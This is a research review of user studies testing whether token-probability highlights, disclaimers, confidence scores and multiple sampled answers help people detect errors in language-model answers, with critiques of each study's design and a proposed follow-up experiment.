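Most text answers can't be tested by running them, as code can, so a highlight may be the only hint of an error a reader gets. Three experiments on highlighted text had different results. In one, colouring doubtful numbers roughly doubled the share of people who avoided a search tool's error. In another, highlights made people resist more bad advice but didn't make them significantly better at telling bad advice from good. In the third, highlighted words made people agree with the model more often but didn't change their accuracy.

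### A search tool with a faulty answer

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first measured how often people are misled by such an error without any highlights. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group used an ordinary search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and gave no sources. Everyone could make up to ten searches per task.

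In the first four tasks, the tool usually gave correct measurements. People chose the right vehicle 95.3% of the time with the tool and 92.3% with the search engine, which was not a significant difference. They took 1.6 minutes per task with the tool and 3.4 with the search engine. The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth task because GPT-3.5 tended to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. On this task, 93% of people chose correctly with the search engine, compared with 47% with the tool.

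The search logs show that 27 of the 51 people with the tool received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 received accurate answers and chose the right one. After seeing a wrong measurement, none of the 27 searched for it again, although each had at least eight searches left. Participants judged the tool's results to be as reliable as the search engine's, and they liked using the tool much more (4.41 versus 3.10 out of 5).

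Whether people received a wrong answer often depended on how they worded the search. Of the 30 people who searched only once, 23 received a wrong answer, and most of them had pasted the task's question into the search box. The seven who received a right answer had tended to put the question in their own words. The tool ran at temperature zero, so the same wording always produced the same answer. A reworded second search might have exposed the mistake, but participants had little reason to try one.

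### Red numbers and a second search

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people complete three vehicle comparisons with a language-model tool. One group saw plain answers, one saw measurements with a probability of 0.5 or less in red, and one saw those measurements in red and the others in green. The tool coloured only measurements, and for a figure such as 47.2 it used only the probability of "47". The researchers switched to the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 didn't provide token probabilities. In pilot tests, schemes with more than two colours had worked less well.

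The third task was the one GPT-3 was likely to get wrong. The table shows the results. The search counts come from the preprint of the same experiments, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023).

| Measure | No highlights | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle in the third task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
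| Searches in the third task | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Searches per task in the first two tasks | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rated reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rated experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both gains in accuracy were significant, but with about 40 people per group their size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from red and green highlights runs from about 11 to 53 percentage points. None of the differences in ratings was significant. The gains also start from a very low base. The group without highlights did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two vehicles, because the tool pointed to the wrong one. With highlights, more than 40% of people still chose the wrong vehicle.

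The searches show that people responded to the red numbers rather than becoming suspicious of everything. Among people without highlights who began by asking for the whole comparison, 2 of 19 made a meaningful follow-up search in the second task, where the tool's answers were right, and 2 of 19 did so in the third, where the answers were wrong. In the two groups with highlights, the number rose between the two tasks from 5 of 24 to 15 of 31.

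This is the clearest evidence that highlighting based on token probabilities can help people avoid an error in text, but the setting was very favourable because the researchers designed it so that low confidence coincided with error. In instructions that participants didn't see, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one in the third task. The model therefore produced mostly accurate numbers with high probabilities in the first two tasks, but often produced wrong numbers with low probabilities in the first search of the third task.

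The hidden measurements also made a second search unusually useful, because the model had the right figures when users searched again in the third task. An ordinary tool might repeat its mistake, especially if the user asked in the same words. An error that the model makes consistently would not have been highlighted in red.

A weaker signal would reduce the effect. If the tool marked only 60% of the wrong answers, and people followed up on 48% of the marked answers and 21% of the unmarked ones, as they did here, they would recheck roughly 37% of the wrong answers (0.6 × 48% + 0.4 × 21%). That is still more than the 11% rechecked without highlights, but only the rechecks that returned a different answer would help.

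The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms, because correct numbers were rarely highlighted in red. Even so, people with red and green highlights took significantly longer over the first two tasks than people without highlights. The red highlights may also have worked partly because the numbers looked odd. The usual mistake was a very small cargo space for a large SUV, and Spatharioti and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people followed up when they saw an implausible number marked red. A plausible wrong number might have prompted fewer second searches.

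### Law-school questions and jars of beans

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants could not make a second search. The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, another online platform, and gave each two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each person also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered before and after reading advice from GPT-4o and could earn a small bonus for correct answers at both stages.

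Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice. The first was plain, and the second ended with a fixed disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. The third highlighted improbable words in two shades of red. The fourth left the final answer implicit, so people had to work it out from the argument or finish the calculation themselves.

The table gives the share of good advice that people followed (RLR), the share of bad advice that they resisted (RSR) and the appropriate reliance ratio. For the jars, good advice is advice that was closer to the true number than the participant's first estimate. Following it is a matter of degree, so Bo and colleagues used the weight of advice:

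weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 420 has a weight of 0.6. The researchers counted advice as followed at thresholds of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, so this person followed the advice at the first two but not the third. Asterisks mark values that differed significantly from those for plain advice.

| Task and measure | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
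|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions, RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Law questions, RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| Law questions, ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars, weight above 0.01, RLR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| Jars, weight above 0.01, RSR | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
| Jars, weight above 0.01, ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Jars, weight above 0.5, RLR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
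| Jars, weight above 0.5, RSR | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| Jars, weight above 0.5, ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Jars, weight above 0.99, RLR | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| Jars, weight above 0.99, RSR | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Jars, weight above 0.99, ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

On the law questions, highlighting raised resistance to bad advice from 0.44 to 0.62. It also seems to have reduced how often people followed good advice, from 66% to 52%, although that fall was not significant. The ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.35, which was also not significant. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from 0.26 to 0.36, a negligible gain with so few answers, while the criterion c fell from 0.28 to −0.13, so most of the change was greater suspicion of all advice.

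The disclaimer did better on these questions, with a ratio of 1.62 (p = 0.04) and a d′ of 0.70, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values appear to be one-sided, because a two-sided test with at most 200 answers per version could not give the reported p = 0.2 for a change as small as 0.66 to 0.71. A two-sided test would roughly double the 0.04. The disclaimer's ratio is also one of 36 comparisons with plain advice in the table, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars.

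For the jars, highlighting had no significant effect at the two lower thresholds. At the strictest threshold, people fully adopted good advice 30% of the time with highlighting, compared with 47% without it. They seem to have moved only part of the way towards the advice.

Highlighting did not help people answer more questions correctly either. They answered 36.0% of the law questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after the advice, with no significant difference between the versions. With highlighting, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they had decided well. Afterwards, people rated whether the advice seemed accurate, was helpful and had made them more confident. Highlighting was the only version they rated significantly lower than plain advice on all three questions. They also spent longer on the highlighted advice.

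Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o generate correct and incorrect advice for the same questions, so that each participant could receive either at random. The wrong advice was therefore written on instruction, not by mistake. A model told to defend option B will give "B" a high probability whether or not B is right. The token probabilities then show how predictable the wording of the argument was, which may have little to do with whether its conclusion is true. This makes the experiment a fair test of how people react to highlights in advice, but a poor test of how much the model's uncertainty about its own answers could help them.

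### Medical answers with three kinds of score

Villavicencio and colleagues let people check. They had 192 participants answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. All participants lived in the United States, none worked in medicine, and the researchers recruited people with a university education. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. The page also offered the answer's links and a Google search panel. Groups of 48 saw the answers with no display or with one of three kinds of uncertainty score:

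- Word-level scores came from token probabilities, with improbable words on a red background.
- Step-level scores came from the model's own percentage estimates, which the researchers then adjusted. A diagram showed the main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with its score.
- The whole-answer score was a single percentage that the model reported, drawn as a bar under the text.

The three displays differ in how the program computed the uncertainty, how it drew it, and how much text each score covers. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method and suitable graphics. They may be right, but the results can't show which of these differences caused an effect.

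| Measure | No display | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0%* | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.09* |

The asterisks mark significant differences from the group with no display, except in the second and third rows, where Villavicencio and colleagues tested only whether the effect of the model being right differed between the groups, and found that it did not. These two rows use the figures in the text of the paper, which average to the overall agreement rates. A table in the paper gives different figures. It puts agreement with wrong answers at 47.2% without a display and 58.3% with highlighted words, a rise of 11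 percentage points instead of 6.

Highlighted words made people more accepting of the answers but no better at detecting errors, according to both the paper's text and its table. The text gives a d′ of 0.90 without a display and 1.02 with highlighted words, while the table gives 0.99 and 0.97. The rise in agreement just reached significance, so its size is uncertain, but there is no sign that the red marks encouraged caution, as they should have. Perhaps people were reassured because most of the text had no strong mark. Some participants said the marks guided their attention, while others found them distracting and described them as "visual noise".

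Step-level scores led people to check outside sources less often. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they had relied on the model's answer. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information". The diagram may have felt like checking, although the model that wrote the answer also produced every argument and score in it.

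This group checked less but was not noticeably less accurate, which suggests that the checks did not help much. In another part of the study, one participant who reported verifying everything carefully and being very confident got half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the results, and they differ in all of them at once.

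| | Spatharioti and colleagues | Bo and colleagues | Villavicencio and colleagues, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between marks and errors | Close, by design | Probably weak, since the wrong advice was made to order | Unclear, since the model reasoned before answering |
| What the marks covered | Measurements only | Improbable words anywhere in the advice | Improbable words anywhere in the answer |
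| Ways to check | A new search, with the right figures supplied | None | Links and a web search |
| The question | Which of two ratios is larger | Difficult logic, or beans hidden in a jar | Difficult medical facts |

#### How well the signal matched the errors

The simplest explanation for the success with vehicles is that the signal matched the errors better. This is consistent with *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025), which reports that entropy detects errors much better on questions that need little or no reasoning. Entropy mainly indicates missing knowledge, though the result also varies with the model. A vehicle's cargo space is a fact the model has either learned or not, while an answer to a logic question can go wrong at any step of an argument that reads smoothly.

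But scores that match errors well do not necessarily help people reject wrong answers. In the medical study, the whole-answer scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The model's reported uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for its four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. Even so, people who saw these scores accepted 55.1% of the wrong answers, slightly more than people who saw no scores.

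Participants' reports of how they checked the answers suggest why. According to the paper's table, people who saw the whole-answer score used their own web search for 53.1% of the wrong answers and 38.4% of the right ones. People who saw no display did so for 57.0% and 48.3%. The score may have saved people some searches on right answers, but it didn't lead to more searches on wrong ones. Do and Geyer's orange highlights matched the errors perfectly but also produced no improvement over plain text.

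#### Whether the marks covered only decisive numbers

The choice in the vehicle task depended on a few measurements, and the tool coloured only those, so a red number showed people exactly which fact to look up. Marks on improbable words are less useful when the error lies in a common phrase. One of the wrong medical answers began with the claim that spironolactone, which lowers the effect of certain hormones, "is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne". Doctors prescribe it for acne, but the FDA has not approved it for that use. Most of the two paragraphs after the false claim explain how the drug works, so a red word there would have sent the reader to the wrong place.

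More selective marks may help people use their time well. People made far fewer wasted checks with U-Lens, Mei and colleagues' tool for ranking doubtful passages, than with the simpler display, but the two also differed in several other ways. None of the three highlighting experiments compared marks on decisive words with marks on every improbable word in the same answers.

#### Whether a second query was cheap

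The vehicle experiments show that being able to check an answer easily helps little without a cue. Without highlights, people in both experiments usually decided after one search. Highlighting numbers in red led people to search more, and Spatharioti and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to these extra searches.

On the law questions, people saw the highlighting but had no way to check the advice. They could only think again, keep their first answer or follow the advice, and highlighting made them keep their first answer more often. Keeping a first answer despite bad advice counted as resistance even when that answer was also wrong, which is one reason why resistance could rise without a significant rise in accuracy.

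People in the medical study had a search panel on the same page, but they still had to find a relevant source, read it and apply it to the question. Some of the model's links were broken or irrelevant. In the vehicle task, by contrast, a second search returned a new answer in the same form, with the correct figures. The results fit the idea that highlighting helps when it prompts a check that is quick and likely to succeed.

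#### How hard the questions were

The difficulty of a task limits how much any mark can help. Once people had the right measurements, they only needed to compare two ratios, and 93% succeeded with an ordinary search engine. On the law questions, people got only 36.0% right on their own, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Someone who correctly distrusted the advice still had to find the right answer among the other options. In the jar task, people could not learn anything about the hidden beans by thinking harder.

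Villavicencio and colleagues also suggest the difficulty of the task as a reason accuracy didn't improve in their study, but it is probably not the whole reason. They modelled the task on the hedging experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, in which people without an AI system answered 74.2% of questions correctly and first-person hedges raised the accuracy of people who had one. The questions in the two studies may not have been equally hard, but people can evidently do better on this kind of question than the 62% to 66% accuracy in the later study.

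Changing one part of the vehicle experiment at a time could separate the four explanations. One group could see the same number of red marks on randomly chosen measurements, and another could see every improbable word in red. A third could use a tool that doesn't receive the right measurements after the first search. If the third group's accuracy fell back towards 26%, most of the original gain would have come from the measurements that the researchers supplied.

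## Results for several answers shown together

Highlighting can mark a date as doubtful, but showing a second answer with a different date also gives the reader an alternative. This helps only if readers notice the conflict and become less willing to accept the wrong answer.

### Answers that contradict themselves

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. People who noticed a contradiction often asked follow-up questions. One participant had to find out whether Tesla introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, and the participant reached the right answer after three more exchanges.

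The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight two-choice questions and, for each question, saw one response from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources. Participants could open the links but were not allowed to search for themselves. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta and the d′ calculated from these rates.

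| Added to the bare answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

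Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of these, from Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it did not, and 73.2% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining.

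The comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because Kim and colleagues did not assign contradictions at random. They looked for contradictions in explanations ChatGPT had already written and found them on only three of the twelve questions, which may differ from the other nine in other ways. All three explanations also contained the fact that corrected the answer. For example, Theta's answer was that skin has more water than the lungs, but its explanation gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Two conflicting samples often contain no such fact to help the reader choose between them. Because none of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, the experiment could not measure whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

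### One, two or three passages

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, studied conflicts between separate answers, which are closer to what resampling produces. They put 20 questions to ChatGPT, then repeated the question, reworded it or asked whether the answer was correct. Comparing the responses in pairs, they found five types of inconsistency:

- *Main answer*: the two responses answer the question differently and support their answers with different details.
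- *Detail volume*: the answer is the same, but one response gives more supporting details.
- *Detail content*: the answer is the same, but the details differ.
- *Detail expansion*: the answer and details are the same, but one response says more about some of them.
- *Paraphrasing*: only the wording differs.

Paraphrasing was the most common type, so a reader who compares raw answers will spend much of the time on differences that don't matter.

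In the experiment, 252 people from the United States and Britain answered a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? They answered before reading one, two or three passages of up to 180 words each. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, the correct answer, or Germany. The researchers assigned 18 people to each of the 14 possible sequences of answers. Participants then answered three comprehension questions, without looking anything up, and rated the model's ability.

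In Lee and colleagues' regression, people who read conflicting passages rated the model's ability 0.16 standard deviations lower, and their comprehension was 0.13 standard deviations higher. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, conflict improved comprehension for people who read two passages but had no significant effect for people who read three. They suggest that three passages were too many to compare carefully, and that many readers went with the majority.

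The gain in comprehension is doubtful. Average scores were similar with and without a conflict, and the gain appeared only after the regression adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. That share already determines whether there is a conflict, because passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong. A regression cannot separate two factors that overlap completely, so its estimate for conflict depends on how the software divides the effect between them.

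Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate models of different accuracy. Showing two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, and the benefit grew with accuracy. Conflicts between the passages can't easily explain this pattern, because they become rare as accuracy rises. At 98% accuracy, only about 4% of pairs would conflict if errors were independent.

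What people did with their first answers is more informative. The table shows Lee and colleagues' counts of people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of their passages.

| Passages read | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | Gave up the right answer for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
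| Three, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When there was no conflict, nearly everyone adopted the model's answer, including 18 of the 19 people who had been right at first. A single dissenting passage made people more likely to keep their own answer, but the effect was about the same whether the majority was right or wrong, with 71% following a right majority and 69% following a wrong one (d′ of about 0.07). The conflict made people more sceptical but did not help them tell which answer was wrong, which is understandable because they could not look anything up and both answers came with plausible details.

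The table leaves out people who read two conflicting passages, because they had no majority to follow. Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model's accuracy is about 90% or lower, but they have no comparable figures for people shown two answers.

In the bridge example, if 1937 is the right year, a reader who sees one answer gets the wrong year, 1931, without any warning 55% of the time. The chance that every answer shown is wrong falls to 30% with two answers and 17% with three. But a reader who goes with the majority of three would still get the wrong year 57% of the time, slightly more often than with one answer. Extra answers therefore help when the reader treats a conflict as a reason to check instead of choosing the majority answer.

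### Ten answers to one question

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) compared showing users one answer with showing them ten. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar sentences in matching colours. After each version, they filled in questionnaires on workload, trust and how human the model seemed.

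The number of answers had no significant effect on any of these ratings, including how reliable people thought the model was. With 19 participants, only a large effect was likely to show up. The study also averaged together questions where the answers agreed and questions where they conflicted. If agreement raised trust and conflict lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The interviews suggest that participants interpreted multiple answers in different ways. One person who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Several others used the ten answers to cross-check facts. But one participant in the light bulb group took the variety as a sign of broad knowledge and called the model "really knowledgeable", while doubting that all the facts were true. Another, who had asked for advice, trusted the model more because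 a larger set of answers was more likely to include something they agreed with.

Agreement among answers could be just as persuasive. A participant who got the same answer about Jupiter ten times thought the model might be drawing on a reliable source. Another said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Both happened to be right about Jupiter, but they would presumably have reacted the same way to a wrong answer that the model kept repeating.

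Swoopes and colleagues studied how people interpret repeated answers, but they did not measure whether participants accepted fewer wrong answers.

### RELIC: from repeated answers to marked claims

In *RELIC*, Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) watched five people compare longer answers in OpenAI's Playground before designing a tool for the task. None generated more than five samples per question. One said they would pick three at random even if they had ten, and another complained of having to "memorize everything" while switching between versions.

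RELIC sends the user's request to the model many times (20 in the paper's main example), displays one answer, and uses the others as evidence about it. As in the method of Farquhar and colleagues, a language model then turns each claim in the displayed answer into a question. For example, "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish" becomes a question about his nationality. A smaller model looks for the reply in each of the other samples, rather than RELIC asking the original model again. This avoids generating new answers, but a sample that never mentions nationality provides no evidence either way.

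The display places a small bar above each key word. The blue part shows the share of samples that support the word, the orange part shows the share that contradict it, and the empty part shows the share without a matching statement. Clicking a word lists the alternatives and how many samples gave each one, and the reader can then open the sentences containing them. If the program has missed a detail, the reader can select it, confirm a suggested question and see how the samples answer it. The reader can also edit the text and have the program check it again.

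Cheng and colleagues tested RELIC with ten people, who used it to check and correct a biography of Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic flamingo. All ten edited the text more than once. They rated the tool 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use and 5.9 for enjoyment, but only 4.6 for confidence in using it. All of them said they would never deliberately ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times and compare the answers.

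Participants made different decisions from the same evidence. Some deleted any detail that most samples left out, while others kept such details as long as no sample contradicted them. When the samples disagreed about Featherstone's birth year, one participant kept 1936 because more than half the samples supported it. Others made a claim vaguer so that more samples would fit it, such as by changing "2007" to "2000s". This is sensible when the reader knows only roughly what is true, but it also shows how easily the goal can shift from accuracy to agreement with the samples. One participant, for example, felt "comfortable" when all the orange bars turned blue.

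The study shows that people are able and willing to use claim-level comparisons. It cannot show that RELIC helps them catch more errors, because it had no comparison group and Cheng and colleagues did not report how many statements in the corrected biographies were true. All participants also worked on the same biography, after an introduction that explained the purpose of the study. Three participants wanted evidence from outside the model or from other models, and one of them pointed out that models can be confidently wrong.

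### Full answers or an agreement score

A designer could also condense the samples into a single line, such as "8 of 10 answers agree", which takes a second to read. Reading ten answers of 150 words each would take about six minutes at 250 words per minute, not counting the time to compare them. Few people will read for that long to answer a routine question, so users shown ten full answers may read only the first two or three.

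But a score leaves out the reasons for doubt, which are sometimes the best clue to what is wrong. In the logic puzzle from Swoopes and colleagues, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In a set of ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. A program that counted these opening answers would report 80% agreement on the wrong person. Yet five of the eight then say that Keira's brother must be younger than her, so anyone who read them closely could see the mistake.

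Reading the answers also helps people judge why they differ. An ambiguous or open question can produce the same score as a lack of knowledge. If half of the answers credit Thomas Edison with the light bulb and half credit earlier inventors, a reader can tell that the question needs refining. Someone shown only "5 of 10 agree" would learn just that the answer may be unreliable.

With both designs, people may treat agreement between answers as independent confirmation, but samples from one model share the same training and so the same misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy computed from five samples had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, so the samples mostly agreed in both cases.

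Full agreement among samples can make an answer seem much more reliable than it is. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and all ten samples agree on 72 of the right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. An answer with full agreement then has an 88% chance of being right (72 out of 82), compared with 80% before the reader sees the samples. If the samples were independent answers to a yes-or-no question, each with an 80% chance of being right, their agreement would raise even odds to about a million to one. A reader who assumes they are independent will see no reason to check, although 12% of the unanimous answers are wrong.

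People already gain confidence from repeated answers without a display that shows several answers together. When Kim and colleagues had 16 participants send ChatGPT follow-up prompts, confidence rose in 19 of 47 tasks and fell in 8, while the final answer changed in only 3. One reason participants gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

A score may make the problem worse, because a reader could take "10 of 10 agree" for a 100% chance of being right. It would help to display the measured accuracy instead. In the example, the tool could state that when all ten answers agree, the shared answer is still wrong about one time in eight. For partial agreement, it could show the two most common answers with their counts, as Lee and colleagues suggest. The reader would then have only two answers to read and a specific conflict to resolve.

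### The missing experiment

A search in October 2026 found no study that showed people either semantic entropy or the share of samples that agree, and counted how many more errors they caught. Such a study may exist, but the best-known experiments with confidence displays used other signals. Villavicencio and colleagues tested confidence percentages that the model itself reported for whole answers, and these did not make people accept fewer wrong answers.

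*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes another experiment, in which 181 people saw confidence scores next to a model's answers to academic multiple-choice questions. The model, Mistral 7B, generated its answers without randomness, so participants did not see a range of samples. The researchers had first tried answers from GPT-3.5, but people accepted nearly all of them, reasonably, since the model was usually right on the selected subjects. A test of agreement scores would face the same difficulty, because a very accurate model makes few errors for people to catch, but results from a weak model may not apply to the tools people use.

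Tests without users have shown that sampling disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on some questions, but studies with users have mostly measured trust, comprehension or satisfaction. The one user study that recorded whether people changed their minds used a single question and gave them no way to check the answers.

An experiment could close much of this gap by showing people the same questions with one answer, two sampled answers, one answer with its agreement score, or one answer with a score taken from another question. The last condition would be a control, like randomly placed highlights. Participants should be able to search the web. The answers should include both stable errors and errors that vary between samples, and the results for each should be reported separately. If people who see "10 of 10 agree" catch fewer stable errors than people who see a plain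 answer, that loss could outweigh the errors that the score helps them catch elsewhere.
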